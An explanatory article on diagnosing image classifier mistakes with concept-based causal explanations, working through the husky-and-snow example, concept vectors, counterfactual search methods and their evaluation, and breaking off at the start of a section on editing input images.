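# Finding the concept that caused a neural network's wrong prediction

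## What it means for a concept to cause one wrong prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a restaurant review, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. None of these numbers comes with a meaning a person can read, so when a network gets an input wrong, its developers can see the mistake but not the reason for it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual remedy as looking through many errors by hand and guessing. Concept-based causal explanation tries to replace the guess with a measurement. A developer lists properties that a person can name, such as snow in the background or blur, changes them one at a time, records how much the output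 changes, and takes the property with the largest effect as the diagnosis.

The standard example is a husky that a model classified as a wolf because there was snow in the picture. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) produced this error by training a classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. This is a planted fault, a defect that experimenters build into a model so that they know the right diagnosis in advance. The defect here is a spurious correlation, because snow and wolves went together in the training data but snow has no bearing on whether an animal is a wolf.

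### Scores, probabilities and log-odds

A network computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A misclassification is an input whose predicted class differs from its true class, though Abid and colleagues also apply their method when the probability of the true class is merely lower than the developer would like.

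With only two classes, it is often easier to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first class's probability to the second's. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and positive values favour the first class. The log-odds equal the difference between the two class scores, so contributions that add up in the scores also add up in the log-odds, but not in the probabilities. The same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near zero or one. For example, a rise in log-odds from 0 to 1 takes the first class's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a rise from 4 to 5 takes it from 0.982 to 0.993.

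### Concepts, and why a heat map does not name one

A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) bases the definition on how people communicate. A model can work with pixels, but people explain things to each other in units that carry meaning. The library of 170 concepts that Abid and colleagues used for natural images included objects, such as mirrors and streets, and less tangible properties, such as stripes, blurriness and greenness.

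Heat maps, an older and more common kind of explanation, colour each part of an image according to how much it contributed to the output, under some formula for contribution. For the husky, a heat map might highlight the lower half of the picture. That region contains snow, but it also contains a pale patch and no grass, and the map would look the same whichever of these the model had used. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes this as a general limitation of such maps, which show where a model detects something but not what it detects.

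The location can also be right while the answer is wrong. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its radiology model, reports that on one set of chest X-rays the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases but answered correctly in only 61.2%. So in at least 29% of cases the model attended to the right place and still answered wrongly. A developer who looked at a map of the model's attention in those cases would learn nothing about what went wrong. The company takes the 90.2% figure as evidence that the model's answers are based on the image, and it may be right.

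A highlighted region may also be one that the model did not use. According to an overview of the field, *xAI-CV* (2025), many heat-map methods produce similar pictures even after the model's weights are randomised, which erases what it had learned. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested attribution more directly in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They kept only X-ray questions where editing the marked region flipped the model's answer and editing the rest of the image did not, which gave them good evidence of which region mattered. Across 3,940 such samples and six models, none of 11 existing methods found the region reliably. One had 100% recall on one dataset but precision below 8%, as happens when a method marks nearly everything. However, Xiong and colleagues excluded every question that a model had answered wrongly, because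 they saw no dependable way to establish the true cause of a wrong answer.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich models, users cannot count on feature scores that satisfy two conditions, completeness and linearity, to do better than random guessing at predicting what happens when a feature changes. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. Linearity requires that, if a model sums separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both conditions.

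Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, so with only one feature, the score equals that difference. Two models that agree at those two points get the same score, even if increasing the feature slightly from its input value raises one model's output and lowers the other's. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score does not imply that changing it has no effect. Plain gradients avoid this problem, but they describe only very small changes, and removing the snow from a photograph is a large change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know, then running the model many times on changed inputs.

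### Interventions and counterfactuals

Changing the input helps only if the change is an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one concept with everything else held as fixed as possible. Comparing the model's outputs on photographs with and without snow is not enough, because those photographs also differ in their animals, cameras and light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill on which the knob controls the flame and the flame cooks the meat. An intervention sets the flame to low directly, leaving the knob on high and everything else upstream of the flame unchanged, and the meat comes out rare instead of well done.

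The notation for this is the do-operator. Writing do(snow = 0) means setting snow to absent, rather than selecting cases where it happens to be absent. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with street photographs in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Suppose cars and bicycles appear together in most of a training set, but a network has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Its "bicycle" outputs will still be higher on pictures with cars, because those pictures usually contain bicycles too. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures is the do-operation. The outputs barely change, which shows that cars were not a cause.

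A counterfactual is the version of the same input, or of its representation inside the network, in which a concept has a different value, such as the same husky on the same day without the snow. Bjøru and colleagues point out that the explanation literature also uses the word for any similar input that gets a different prediction. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses it roughly this way, to mean an image that changes the classification while staying close to the original. That search starts from the label and looks for a change that produces it, whereas measuring an effect starts by changing a chosen concept and records the output, even if it stays the same.

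### The husky, worked through

Suppose a small model that tells huskies from wolves uses three concepts, each present (1) or absent (0):

log-odds of husky = 1.0 × pointed ears − 3.0 × snow + 1.5 × collar

The photograph shows a husky in snow, with pointed ears and no collar. The log-odds of husky are 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, a probability of 0.12, so the model labels the photograph "wolf". Three interventions are available.

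| Change | Log-odds of husky | Probability of husky | Effect on probability | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.0 | 0.12 | – | wolf |
| Remove the snow | 1.0 | 0.73 | +0.61 | husky |
| Add a collar | −0.5 | 0.38 | +0.26 | wolf |
| Remove the pointed ears | −3.0 | 0.05 | −0.07 | wolf |

Snow has the largest effect, and removing it is the only single change that corrects the label. Removing the collar triples the probability of the correct label, but the network still predicts the wrong one. Removing the ears makes the correct label less likely.

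### The individual effect and the average effect

Each entry in the effect column is an individual causal concept effect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, define it for a model f, an actual input x, a new concept value c′ and the circumstances u that gave rise to the input:

individual effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x)

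Here u is everything about the situation other than the concept, such as the particular dog, camera and afternoon. The E stands for an expected value, which is needed because the same situation with the concept changed could produce more than one picture or piece of text. In practice researchers take one counterfactual input x′ and compute f(x′) − f(x). The output is usually a list of class probabilities, so strictly the effect is a list too. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) spells this out in its restatement of the definition. For the snow, that list is +0.61 for husky and −0.61 for wolf.

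In medicine, nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, because the patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome never happens. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite this as the reason researchers so often settle for averages over a population. A classifier is easier to study because anyone with access can run it twice. But nobody photographed this husky on grass, so the second input has to be made by editing the original photo, and the uncertainty lies in how good that edit is.

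The average causal concept effect came first. Goyal and colleagues defined it for a concept that is present or absent, over the process that generates the images I:

average effect = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

A concept's average effect is the model's mean output when the concept is in every image minus its mean output when the concept is in none. Both definitions assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when concepts exclude each other, as day and night do.

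Both effects also concern the model's predictions, and a concept may affect real outcomes differently. Abraham and colleagues found that changing the service described in a review from bad to good raised human readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average and one language model's predicted ratings by 1.42.

Goyal and colleagues argue that averages are more informative for judging a model's overall robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. However, averages are a poor guide to a single error. In the little husky model, removing snow adds 3.0 to the log-odds of any snowy photograph because the formula contains no interactions between concepts, but real networks do have such interactions. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of huskies in snow. In 90 of them the dogs wear harnesses, and the network has learned that snow and a harness together suggest a sled dog, so removing the snow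 lowers the probability of husky by 0.10. In the other ten, removing it raises that probability by 0.60. The mean effect of removal is −0.03, so on average snow slightly helps the network recognise huskies, even though it strongly hinders recognition in those ten photographs.

Opposite effects can also cancel completely in an average. For example, removing the snow raises the probability of the true class by 0.61 for the husky and lowers it by 0.61 for a wolf with the same three concept values, so the average effect is zero. Abraham and colleagues also define an absolute effect, but they take the absolute value only after averaging over inputs, so it would still be zero here. Their main measure is the individual effect, because they consider the most practical question to be why a model produced its output for an actual input.

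Wang and colleagues repeat an example that makes the same point without a model. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. You call heads, and the coin lands tails. On average, calling heads instead of tails makes no difference to your winnings, but on this toss it cost you $10,000. Investigating one wrong prediction is like assessing your call after the toss, when the outcome is already known.

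### What "largest effect" leaves open

The husky example came out cleanly because the formula had already settled several choices that a real diagnosis has to make.

Which concept counts as the cause can depend on which output is measured. Abid and colleagues look for changes that raise the probability of the true class. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove objects from an image and measure how far the score of the predicted class falls. With two classes, a fall in one probability is an equal rise in the other, but with three or more the two measures can disagree. Suppose a network gives a husky photograph 0.80 for wolf, 0.12 for husky and 0.08 for malamute. Recolouring the grey coat changes these to 0.30, 0.12 and 0.58, while removing the snow changes them to 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08. The coat is the cause if we measure the fall in wolf, which is 0.50 for the coat and 0.35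 for the snow. But husky rises only when the snow is removed, so the snow is the cause if we measure the true class. The gap between wolf and husky also favours the snow, with a change of 0.70 against 0.50. For an error, the true class or the gap seems the better choice, because the developer wants to know why the network predicted "wolf" instead of "husky", and a change that merely swaps one wrong prediction for another does not explain that.

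A concept's measured effect also depends on the scale used. Russo and colleagues report both the percentage fall in confidence, counting any rise as zero, and the change in log-odds. In the two-class example, removing the ears makes "wolf" more probable, so it scores zero on the first measure. It scores 1.0 on the second, a third of the figure for snow.

A concept's effect also depends on what it is changed to. A formula can simply specify "no snow", but in a photograph something else has to cover the ground, and grass and sand may have effects of their own. In the restaurant reviews, changing bad food to good moved one model's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while deleting all mention of the food moved it by 1.00. Removal also can't explain a prediction caused by something being absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that masking parts of a scan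 is ill suited to explaining why a model classified it as free of tumours. Similarly, a method that can only delete could never identify the missing collar. Even when a method can remove a concept, it may not be able to insert it. In experiments on image-captioning models, *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) found that operations that failed to insert an object could still remove one.

For concepts that come in degrees, the ranking also depends on the unit. For example, the husky formula could include a term of −0.02 for each step of brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, with the constant adjusted so that this photograph, at brightness 200, still has log-odds of −2.0. Darkening the photograph by one step then adds 0.02 to the log-odds. Darkening it to 100 adds 2.0, which is less than removing the snow adds. Darkening it to black adds 4.0, which is more than removing the snow adds, but it also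 erases the picture. Abid and colleagues define one unit as the largest amount of the concept in the examples they used to learn it. This is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on the most extreme of those examples.

A ranking always puts some concept first, even if every effect is tiny. Xiong and colleagues pick the anatomical region with the largest effect, but they also set a threshold. If no intervention lowers the probability of the model's original answer below 75% of its starting value, they conclude that no single concept drives the prediction. Several concepts may still drive it together, and Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that existing causal methods consider only single concepts.

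### What moved the output, what training did, and what would repair it

Even a correctly estimated effect identifies only what in this input changed the output, which is less than a developer usually wants to know. It does not identify what in training made the model respond that way or what change would repair the model, although people often talk as if it did.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour despite this correlation. Flipping a bar's colour left the prediction unchanged, so the effect of colour was zero. A spurious correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to suspect that a network relies on a concept, but it doesn't prove it. Nor does a concept's effect on a prediction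 show what in the training data caused it. A coefficient of −3.0 on snow could come from a training set in which all the wolves stood in snow, or from one in which somebody had mislabelled the snowy huskies. The effect on this photograph would be identical, so we would have to examine the training data to tell which had happened.

Repairing an error is a separate step from finding the concept that caused it. Abid and colleagues imagine two cases. A pathologist finds that a downloaded model fails on his slides because their hues differ from those in its training images, so he adjusts the slides' colours before running the model. A dermatologist finds that her model fails at another hospital because the patients there differ in skin colour and age, so she needs to collect more varied training data. In both cases the diagnosis is a concept that differs between two sets of images, but only the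 second repair requires retraining the model. Recourse, which Bjøru and colleagues describe as finding a feasible change that would alter a decision, is also separate from repair. Cropping the snow out of the husky photograph would get that photograph the right label, but the model would still mistake the next husky in snow for a wolf.

Deleting the snow term from the husky model removes the cause of the original error, but it also removes the model's only evidence for "wolf". The log-odds for the husky photograph rise from −2.0 to 1.0, and the model now labels it correctly. A wolf in snow, with pointed ears and no collar, also had log-odds of −2.0, and the model had been labelling it correctly. Without the snow term, its log-odds also rise to 1.0, and the model labels it a husky.

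## Changing concepts inside the network

The husky formula had a term for snow, so removing the snow meant setting one number to zero, but a neural network has no such term. It passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Hundreds of these activations may carry some information about snow. To change the snow inside the network, one must first find the combination of activations that represents it.

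### From example images to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way of doing this. For a concept such as stripes, an analyst collects striped images and random images, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has 512 activations, each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped images from the random ones. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The network doesn't need retraining, and its training data doesn't need labels for stripes. In one test, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough.

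Kim and colleagues then measured how the score for a class responds to a tiny step along the vector:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, v is the concept vector, and h is the part of the network that turns the activations into the class score. The gradient ∇h is the rate at which the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive for a photograph of a zebra, adding a small amount of the "stripes" vector to that layer's activations would raise the zebra score.

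S(x) describes one image, but the published test reports a score for a whole class, which is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues argued that explanations of single images can contradict each other within a class, which reduces users' trust, and that someone with one heat map per picture has to look through them all before concluding anything about the class. Even a random set of images produces a vector, so to exclude meaningless ones they refitted each vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept the concept only if the class scores differed consistently from 0.5.

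A class score does little to explain a single wrong prediction. It counts the images in which a concept pushes the prediction toward the class but ignores how strongly, so a concept with a very slight positive effect in every image scores a perfect 1.0. Kim and colleagues came closest to diagnosing errors when they tested a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often gave grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1. They found that the model's grade 1 score was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The finding is a useful clue to why the model often made this error, but it doesn't explain any particular patient's grade.

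Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), in *CoCoX*, applied concept vectors to single images. Their method looks for the fewest concepts to add or delete to switch the network's prediction to another chosen class. In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the example of changing a prediction from goat to sheep by adding wool and removing the beard and horns. To find the concepts, an algorithm cuts out the image regions that most influence the network's predictions and groups similar ones, treating each group as a concept. For 80 classes of everyday images, this produced 57 concepts after the researchers removed noisy ones by hand, because they found no automatic way to do it. The search changes activations, and Akula and colleagues say that they were not trying to produce realistic images.

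### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Abid and colleagues built their method specifically for mistakes. It starts from the library of 170 concepts, each with 100 images that show it and 100 that do not. For each concept, they fitted a linear separator to the activations just before the last layer of ResNet18, a standard image network, and tested the separator on held-back images. They dropped any concept whose separator was less than 70% accurate; guessing would be about 50% accurate. This removed only "mouse" (68%) and "awning" (66%). They kept "snow", whose separator was 84% accurate and so misjudged about one image in six.

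A separator gives every image a margin, which is its distance from the boundary: positive if the concept seems present, negative if it seems absent. Abid and colleagues multiplied each concept vector by the largest margin seen in that concept's examples, which makes that margin one unit. For a misclassified image x with true class y, a search then finds a list of weights w, one per concept, that minimises

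−log p(y | b(x) + wC) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂, subject to w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max

In this formula, b(x) is the image's activations, C is the table of scaled concept vectors, and wC is the weighted sum that the method adds to the activations. The rest of the network turns the edited activations into p(y), the probability of the true class.

The term −log p(y) is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the true class becomes more probable. For the husky in section one, it would be 2.1 at the original probability of 0.12 and 0.3 at a probability of 0.73. The next term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by α = 0.1. This penalty shrinks each weight at the same rate however small the weight already is, so most weights end at exactly zero and the explanation stays short enough to read. The last term, with β = 0.01, mildly penalizes the overall size of the edit.

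The bounds keep the edit plausible. If the separator classifies a concept as already present in the image, its upper bound is zero, so the search cannot add more of it. Otherwise, the search can add the concept only until the margin reaches the largest value seen in the examples. If the largest margin for snow is 4 and this image has a margin of −1, the upper bound is (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 units. Matching lower bounds stop the search from removing a concept that is absent.

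The search takes many small steps downhill on this objective and resets any weight that goes out of bounds to the nearest permitted value. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one ordinary processor and does not need the model's training data. A large positive weight means adding the concept would help correct the error, and a large negative weight means removing it would.

Abid and colleagues also tested a simpler version that changes one concept at a time:

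effect of concept i = p(y | b(x) + cᵢ) − p(y | b(x))

Here cᵢ is one unit of concept i. This method applies the "largest effect" rule from section one to activations. It has no penalties to tune, but it also has no bounds. When Abid and colleagues trained a model on images of dogs either in water or on beds, this simple version explained errors by the absence of both concepts, even for a dog that was already in water. The bounded search gave a lower score to the concept already present.

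### Tests with planted faults

To test the method's diagnoses, Abid and colleagues trained 20 models to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set of 750 images, one animal always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. For each model, they then took 50 misclassified images that showed the animal without that concept. The correct diagnosis was therefore the missing concept, and the method should suggest adding it.

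| Method | True concept in top three | Typical rank of true concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full search | 95% | 1.85 |
| One concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| Full search on a control model with no planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Sensitivity S(x) for the single image | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The contrast with the control model is the strongest evidence here, because it shows that the method was responding to the fault and not just to what dogs usually look like. However, the control results for individual models in the paper's appendix average about 7%, not 4%. The control score is zero for 17 of the 20 pairs, but 50% for dogs with horses and 66% for birds with water. For those two pairs, a correct diagnosis of the faulty model is much weaker evidence.

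The full search's lead over the simple version comes mostly from one model. On the model trained on dogs with chairs, the full search scored 98% and the simple version 36%. Without that model, their averages are 94.3% and 93.6%. Across all 20 models, the simple version scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on seven. The comparison with CoCoX is also only approximate. Abid and colleagues could not find the algorithm in its public code or the settings in its paper, so they wrote their own version, which left out the step that selects concepts for each class.

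The experiment is also easier than it looks. Abid and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network and edited the activations just before it. That layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations, so adding a unit of snow changes the "dog" score by the same amount for every photograph. The one-at-a-time ranking varies between misclassified dogs only because their images have different rival classes, and it would be identical for all of them if there were two classes instead of five. The 50 images per model are therefore far from 50 independent tests, and a fault that a network learned throughout its layers could be harder to find. The linear last layer also makes it hard to explain the fall from 91% to 0.3%, which is below chance, for single-image sensitivity, since that method uses the same vectors on the same layer and differs mainly in the length of the step.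 I would not conclude from this result that gradients are useless for single errors.

A search can also find a model's fault without finding the cause of each error. The elephant model, trained on elephants with buildings, was right on 82% of elephants with a building and 72% of those without. If adding a building never hurts, it would correct about 10 of every 28 errors on elephants without one. Yet the full search put "building" in its top three for every misclassified elephant. Snow made a much larger difference to the dog model, which was right 76% of the time with snow and 12% without, so the lack of snow probably did cause most of its errors.

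Abid and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker correlations. The search still found the companion concept in most scenarios when only about 20% of the training images contained it. It's less clear that the companion is the right answer at that level, because a model that has seen most of its dogs without snow may not rely much on snow. Goyal and colleagues' bar-sorting network learned not to use a colour even though it matched the label 90% of the time.

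Abid and colleagues also removed the true concept from the library to see which concepts the method would choose instead. For dogs trained with beds, the top five were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which would lead most people to the bed. For dogs trained with snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. For elephants trained with buildings, they were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket. Abid and colleagues describe such lists as hints. The bed list is a useful hint, but a developer who received the elephant list would probably start looking for farm animals, and the output includes no warning that the real cause is missing from the library.

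In another test, Abid and colleagues took 25 photographs of green Granny Smith apples and gradually turned them grey until a pretrained network began to misclassify them. The weight on "greenness" rose with the amount of green removed, both on average and for most of the apples. This test supports the method in a way that the models' training sets cannot, because the correct diagnosis comes from a known change to a real photograph.

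### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

The medical tests used naturally occurring faults. The first model sorted skin photographs into 114 conditions and was right 20% of the time. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin types and 24 of the darkest. Abid and colleagues added eight clinical concepts to the library and examined the 24 test photographs of this condition on dark skin that the model misclassified. In 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. For other photographs, the search identified blur, body hair or too little zoom, and a dermatologist judged these explanations plausible.

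The second model was trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, using only frontal chest X-rays. Abid and colleagues gave it X-rays from another hospital and picked 150 side views that it had misclassified. The concept "lateral view" had the largest negative weight in all 150.

These results fit what we know about the training data, but they do not show that skin tone or viewing angle caused the errors. The skin model got four in five photographs wrong overall, so it would have misclassified many of these patients whatever their skin tone. Comparing them with light-skinned patients would not help, because the bounds forbid removing dark skin from a photograph that does not show it. It would be better to run the same photographs through a model trained on balanced skin types, much like the control model in the animal experiment. The X-ray test needs a comparison model whose training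 data included side views. If the edit in that test also came just before a linear last layer, the 150 matching answers may be close to one answer repeated 150 times, since the model has only two classes.

The skin experiment also produced explanations such as "water" and "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suggest that these vectors happen to resemble skin textures for which the library has no concept, and that users can discard them. This is reasonable in practice, but users who keep only the explanations that look sensible are partly relying on the guesswork that the method was meant to replace.

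### Taking concepts from text

Collecting 200 images for every concept is slow, and the choice of images affects the explanation. Kim, Oh and colleagues (*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, 2023) built vectors for the same concepts twice, each time from a different random selection of 30 images. The two "stripe" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, and such misalignment was common across the 170 concepts. When they used both sets of vectors to explain the same predictions, the concept rankings agreed poorly. Abid and colleagues recommend using more images than this, so the test may overstate how unstable their method was as they ran it.

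Their alternative, CounTEX, takes its concepts from text. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a shared space so that a picture lies near its description. The direction for stripes is the position of "A photo of striped object" minus the position of "A photo of object". A small network translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, where CounTEX adds a weighted sum of concept directions. A second small network translates the result back, and the classifier's last layer turns it into a prediction. The search for weights resembles that of Abid and colleagues, with an extra penalty for moving far from the original image, and it stops when the prediction changes to the desired class.

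In one example, a classifier labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros. CounTEX put the most positive weight on "water" and the most negative on "field". When Kim, Oh and colleagues edited the photograph to put water behind the animal, the classifier labelled it correctly. The training data also often showed rhinoceroses against fields and hippopotamuses against water. This is a single case, but editing the photograph tested the diagnosis without relying on the concept vectors being right.

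Their main comparison is weaker evidence of faithfulness. They used two datasets that list the attributes of each class, such as stripes for zebras, and checked whether each method gave higher weights to attributes of the target class than to attributes of the original class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81 and the earlier method between 0.58 and 0.71. But these lists describe the animals rather than what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a faithful explanation will include snow and score lower on this test.

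Translating between the two spaces also introduces errors. With the full training set, the normalised error ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 across the networks, while the distance between two different images of the same class ranged from 0.68 to 0.77. The translation therefore preserves much of an image, but the edited activations also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to the concept. The extra training for a round trip should reduce this problem, but it cannot guarantee that a step towards "water" changes only that concept when translated back.

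### Is a step along a concept vector an intervention?

When adding a vector to a network's activations changes its output, the edit caused the change, but it is less certain that the change is due to the concept the vector is meant to represent.

A weight from a search is the amount of a concept that the search added or removed, not the effect on the output, which may be much more sensitive to one concept than another. Suppose a husky photograph has log-odds of −4 for husky. Removing a full unit of snow would add 6, but the bounds allow only half a unit. Adding a unit of collar would add 2, and the bounds allow 1.2 units. The search uses the full amount allowed for both, and the log-odds rise to 1.4. Collar has the larger weight, 1.2 against 0.5, although snow contributed 3.0 to the change and collar only 2.4. A weight of zero can also mislead, because if snow and ice have nearly the same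 vector, the search may use only one of them, even though either would have a large effect alone. The one-at-a-time version is therefore the better measure of an effect, and the planted faults showed that using it loses little accuracy.

Even a single step may go in the wrong direction, because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, A and B. Snow raises only A, while glare, which occurs independently of snow, raises A and B equally. The best way to detect snow is to compute A minus B, which cancels the glare, so a step along the concept vector raises A and lowers B by the same amount. If the network's output depends only on B, this step changes the output even though real snow has no effect on it. If the network instead adds A and B, real snow changes the output but the step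 does not.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed that this happens in real networks. They made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin, and recorded how the activations moved. Vectors from linear separators detected the concept better than a simpler vector, the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. But the simpler vector aligned better with the movement in every layer tested, on all three datasets. In the example with glare, this average difference is exactly one unit of A. Using it would improve Abid and colleagues' method and require no other changes.

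Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use the same distinction in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They learn one direction for detecting each concept and another for changing it, then combine the two to estimate how much the concept contributed to a prediction at each place in an image. The method finds its own concepts and names them afterwards by matching them to labelled images. Doumanoglou and colleagues have so far used it to correct a model's behaviour only in a toy setting.

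Even a better direction does not isolate a concept that rarely appears alone. The average difference between pictures with and without grass will include green. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues noted from the start that related concepts often have overlapping vectors. If the vectors for grass and green have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an image 4 steps along the grass vector also moves it 2 steps along the green one, so the measured effect combines both concepts. In a comparison by Kim, Oh and colleagues, the method of Abid and colleagues attributed a "Granny Smith" prediction to grass, although the picture contained only a green apple. The method's bounds forbid removing an absent concept, but they did not prevent this error because they rely on the same separator, which had presumably classified the apple's colour as grass.

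Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such overlaps and two other problems in *Explaining Explainability*. Vectors for the same concept at different layers do not generally have equivalent effects on the output, so a diagnosis can depend on the layer. A vector can also encode where a concept appears, such as stripes on the left of the image, if the examples or the network are biased towards one position. In a skin cancer task, they found that the choice of example images without the concept could substantially change a vector's meaning. They recommend building vectors at several layers, checking how related concepts overlap and plotting where in the image each vector responds. These checks take much less work than repairing a model based on a wrong diagnosis.

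An edit may also produce activations that no real image would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains geometrically how this can happen when an edit copies some activations from one input into another. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from its centre. Adding several concept vectors can have the same result, because Abid and colleagues' bounds check each concept separately. The network was never trained on such points, so its output there may be poor evidence of how it treats real photographs. "Lateral view" is an extreme case, since it's unclear what a side-on X-ray would look like without its side-on view.

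*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) replaces the straight step with a path that follows the curved region where natural activations lie. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot answers, measures how far an edited activation lies from the natural average, relative to the natural spread, and flags distances above 2. This check would need a different threshold for concept vectors. If the 512 activations in ResNet18's second-to-last layer followed a bell curve, even natural images would lie about 23 from the average by this measure.

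Another option is to view the edit as an image. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) fits concept vectors for chest X-rays inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Adding or subtracting the vector for an enlarged heart therefore produces a picture that a radiologist can inspect. However, the vector comes from the autoencoder, not from the classifier whose error needs explaining, so this approach is close to editing the image itself.

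*Why Fake?* (2026) instead checks whether the edit corrects the error. It changes concepts inside detectors of faked faces, sets the size of each change from the range of values seen in the data, and counts how many misclassified samples the change corrects. The test is sensible, but many directions can change a prediction if the push is large enough, so the count should be compared with the count for random directions of the same length. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to decide which of their concepts have a significant influence.

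All the methods that try to correct an error also require the correct label. Abid and colleagues' search raises the probability of the true class, so someone must label the image and notice the mistake before the search can begin. On unlabelled images in everyday use, the method can show what would turn one class into another, but not which of the two is wrong. If a photograph of a wolf is mislabelled "husky" and the model predicts "wolf", the search will still return a concept, and a developer who acts on it may damage a model that was right.

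## Removing or editing the concept in the input

The methods in the previous section need access to the network's activations. Companies that offer a classifier as an online service rarely give that access, but anyone who can submit a photograph can also submit an edited copy and compare the two outputs. Testing eight concepts this way takes nine queries, one for the original photograph and one for each edit. An edit to the input is also easier to check, because a person can look at the photograph and see whether the snow has gone.

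The edit has to change only the concept being tested. If an editor removes the snow from a photo of a dog but also darkens the sky and smooths the dog's fur, the change in the network's output is the combined effect of all three edits, and comparing the outputs before and after isn't enough to tell how much each one contributed.

### Deleting objects one at a time

OCCAM, the method of Russo and colleagues, automates the procedure with three existing models. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, lists the concepts in a photograph without a fixed vocabulary. SAM3, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. LaMa, an inpainting model, then erases one marked region at a time and fills the hole to match its surroundings. The effect of concept i is the fall in the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted:

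effect of concept i = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃ᵢ)

Here x is the photograph, x̃ᵢ is the copy without concept i, and ŷ is the predicted class. OCCAM drops any concept that SAM3 cannot locate, so it is poorly suited to properties without an outline, such as blur.

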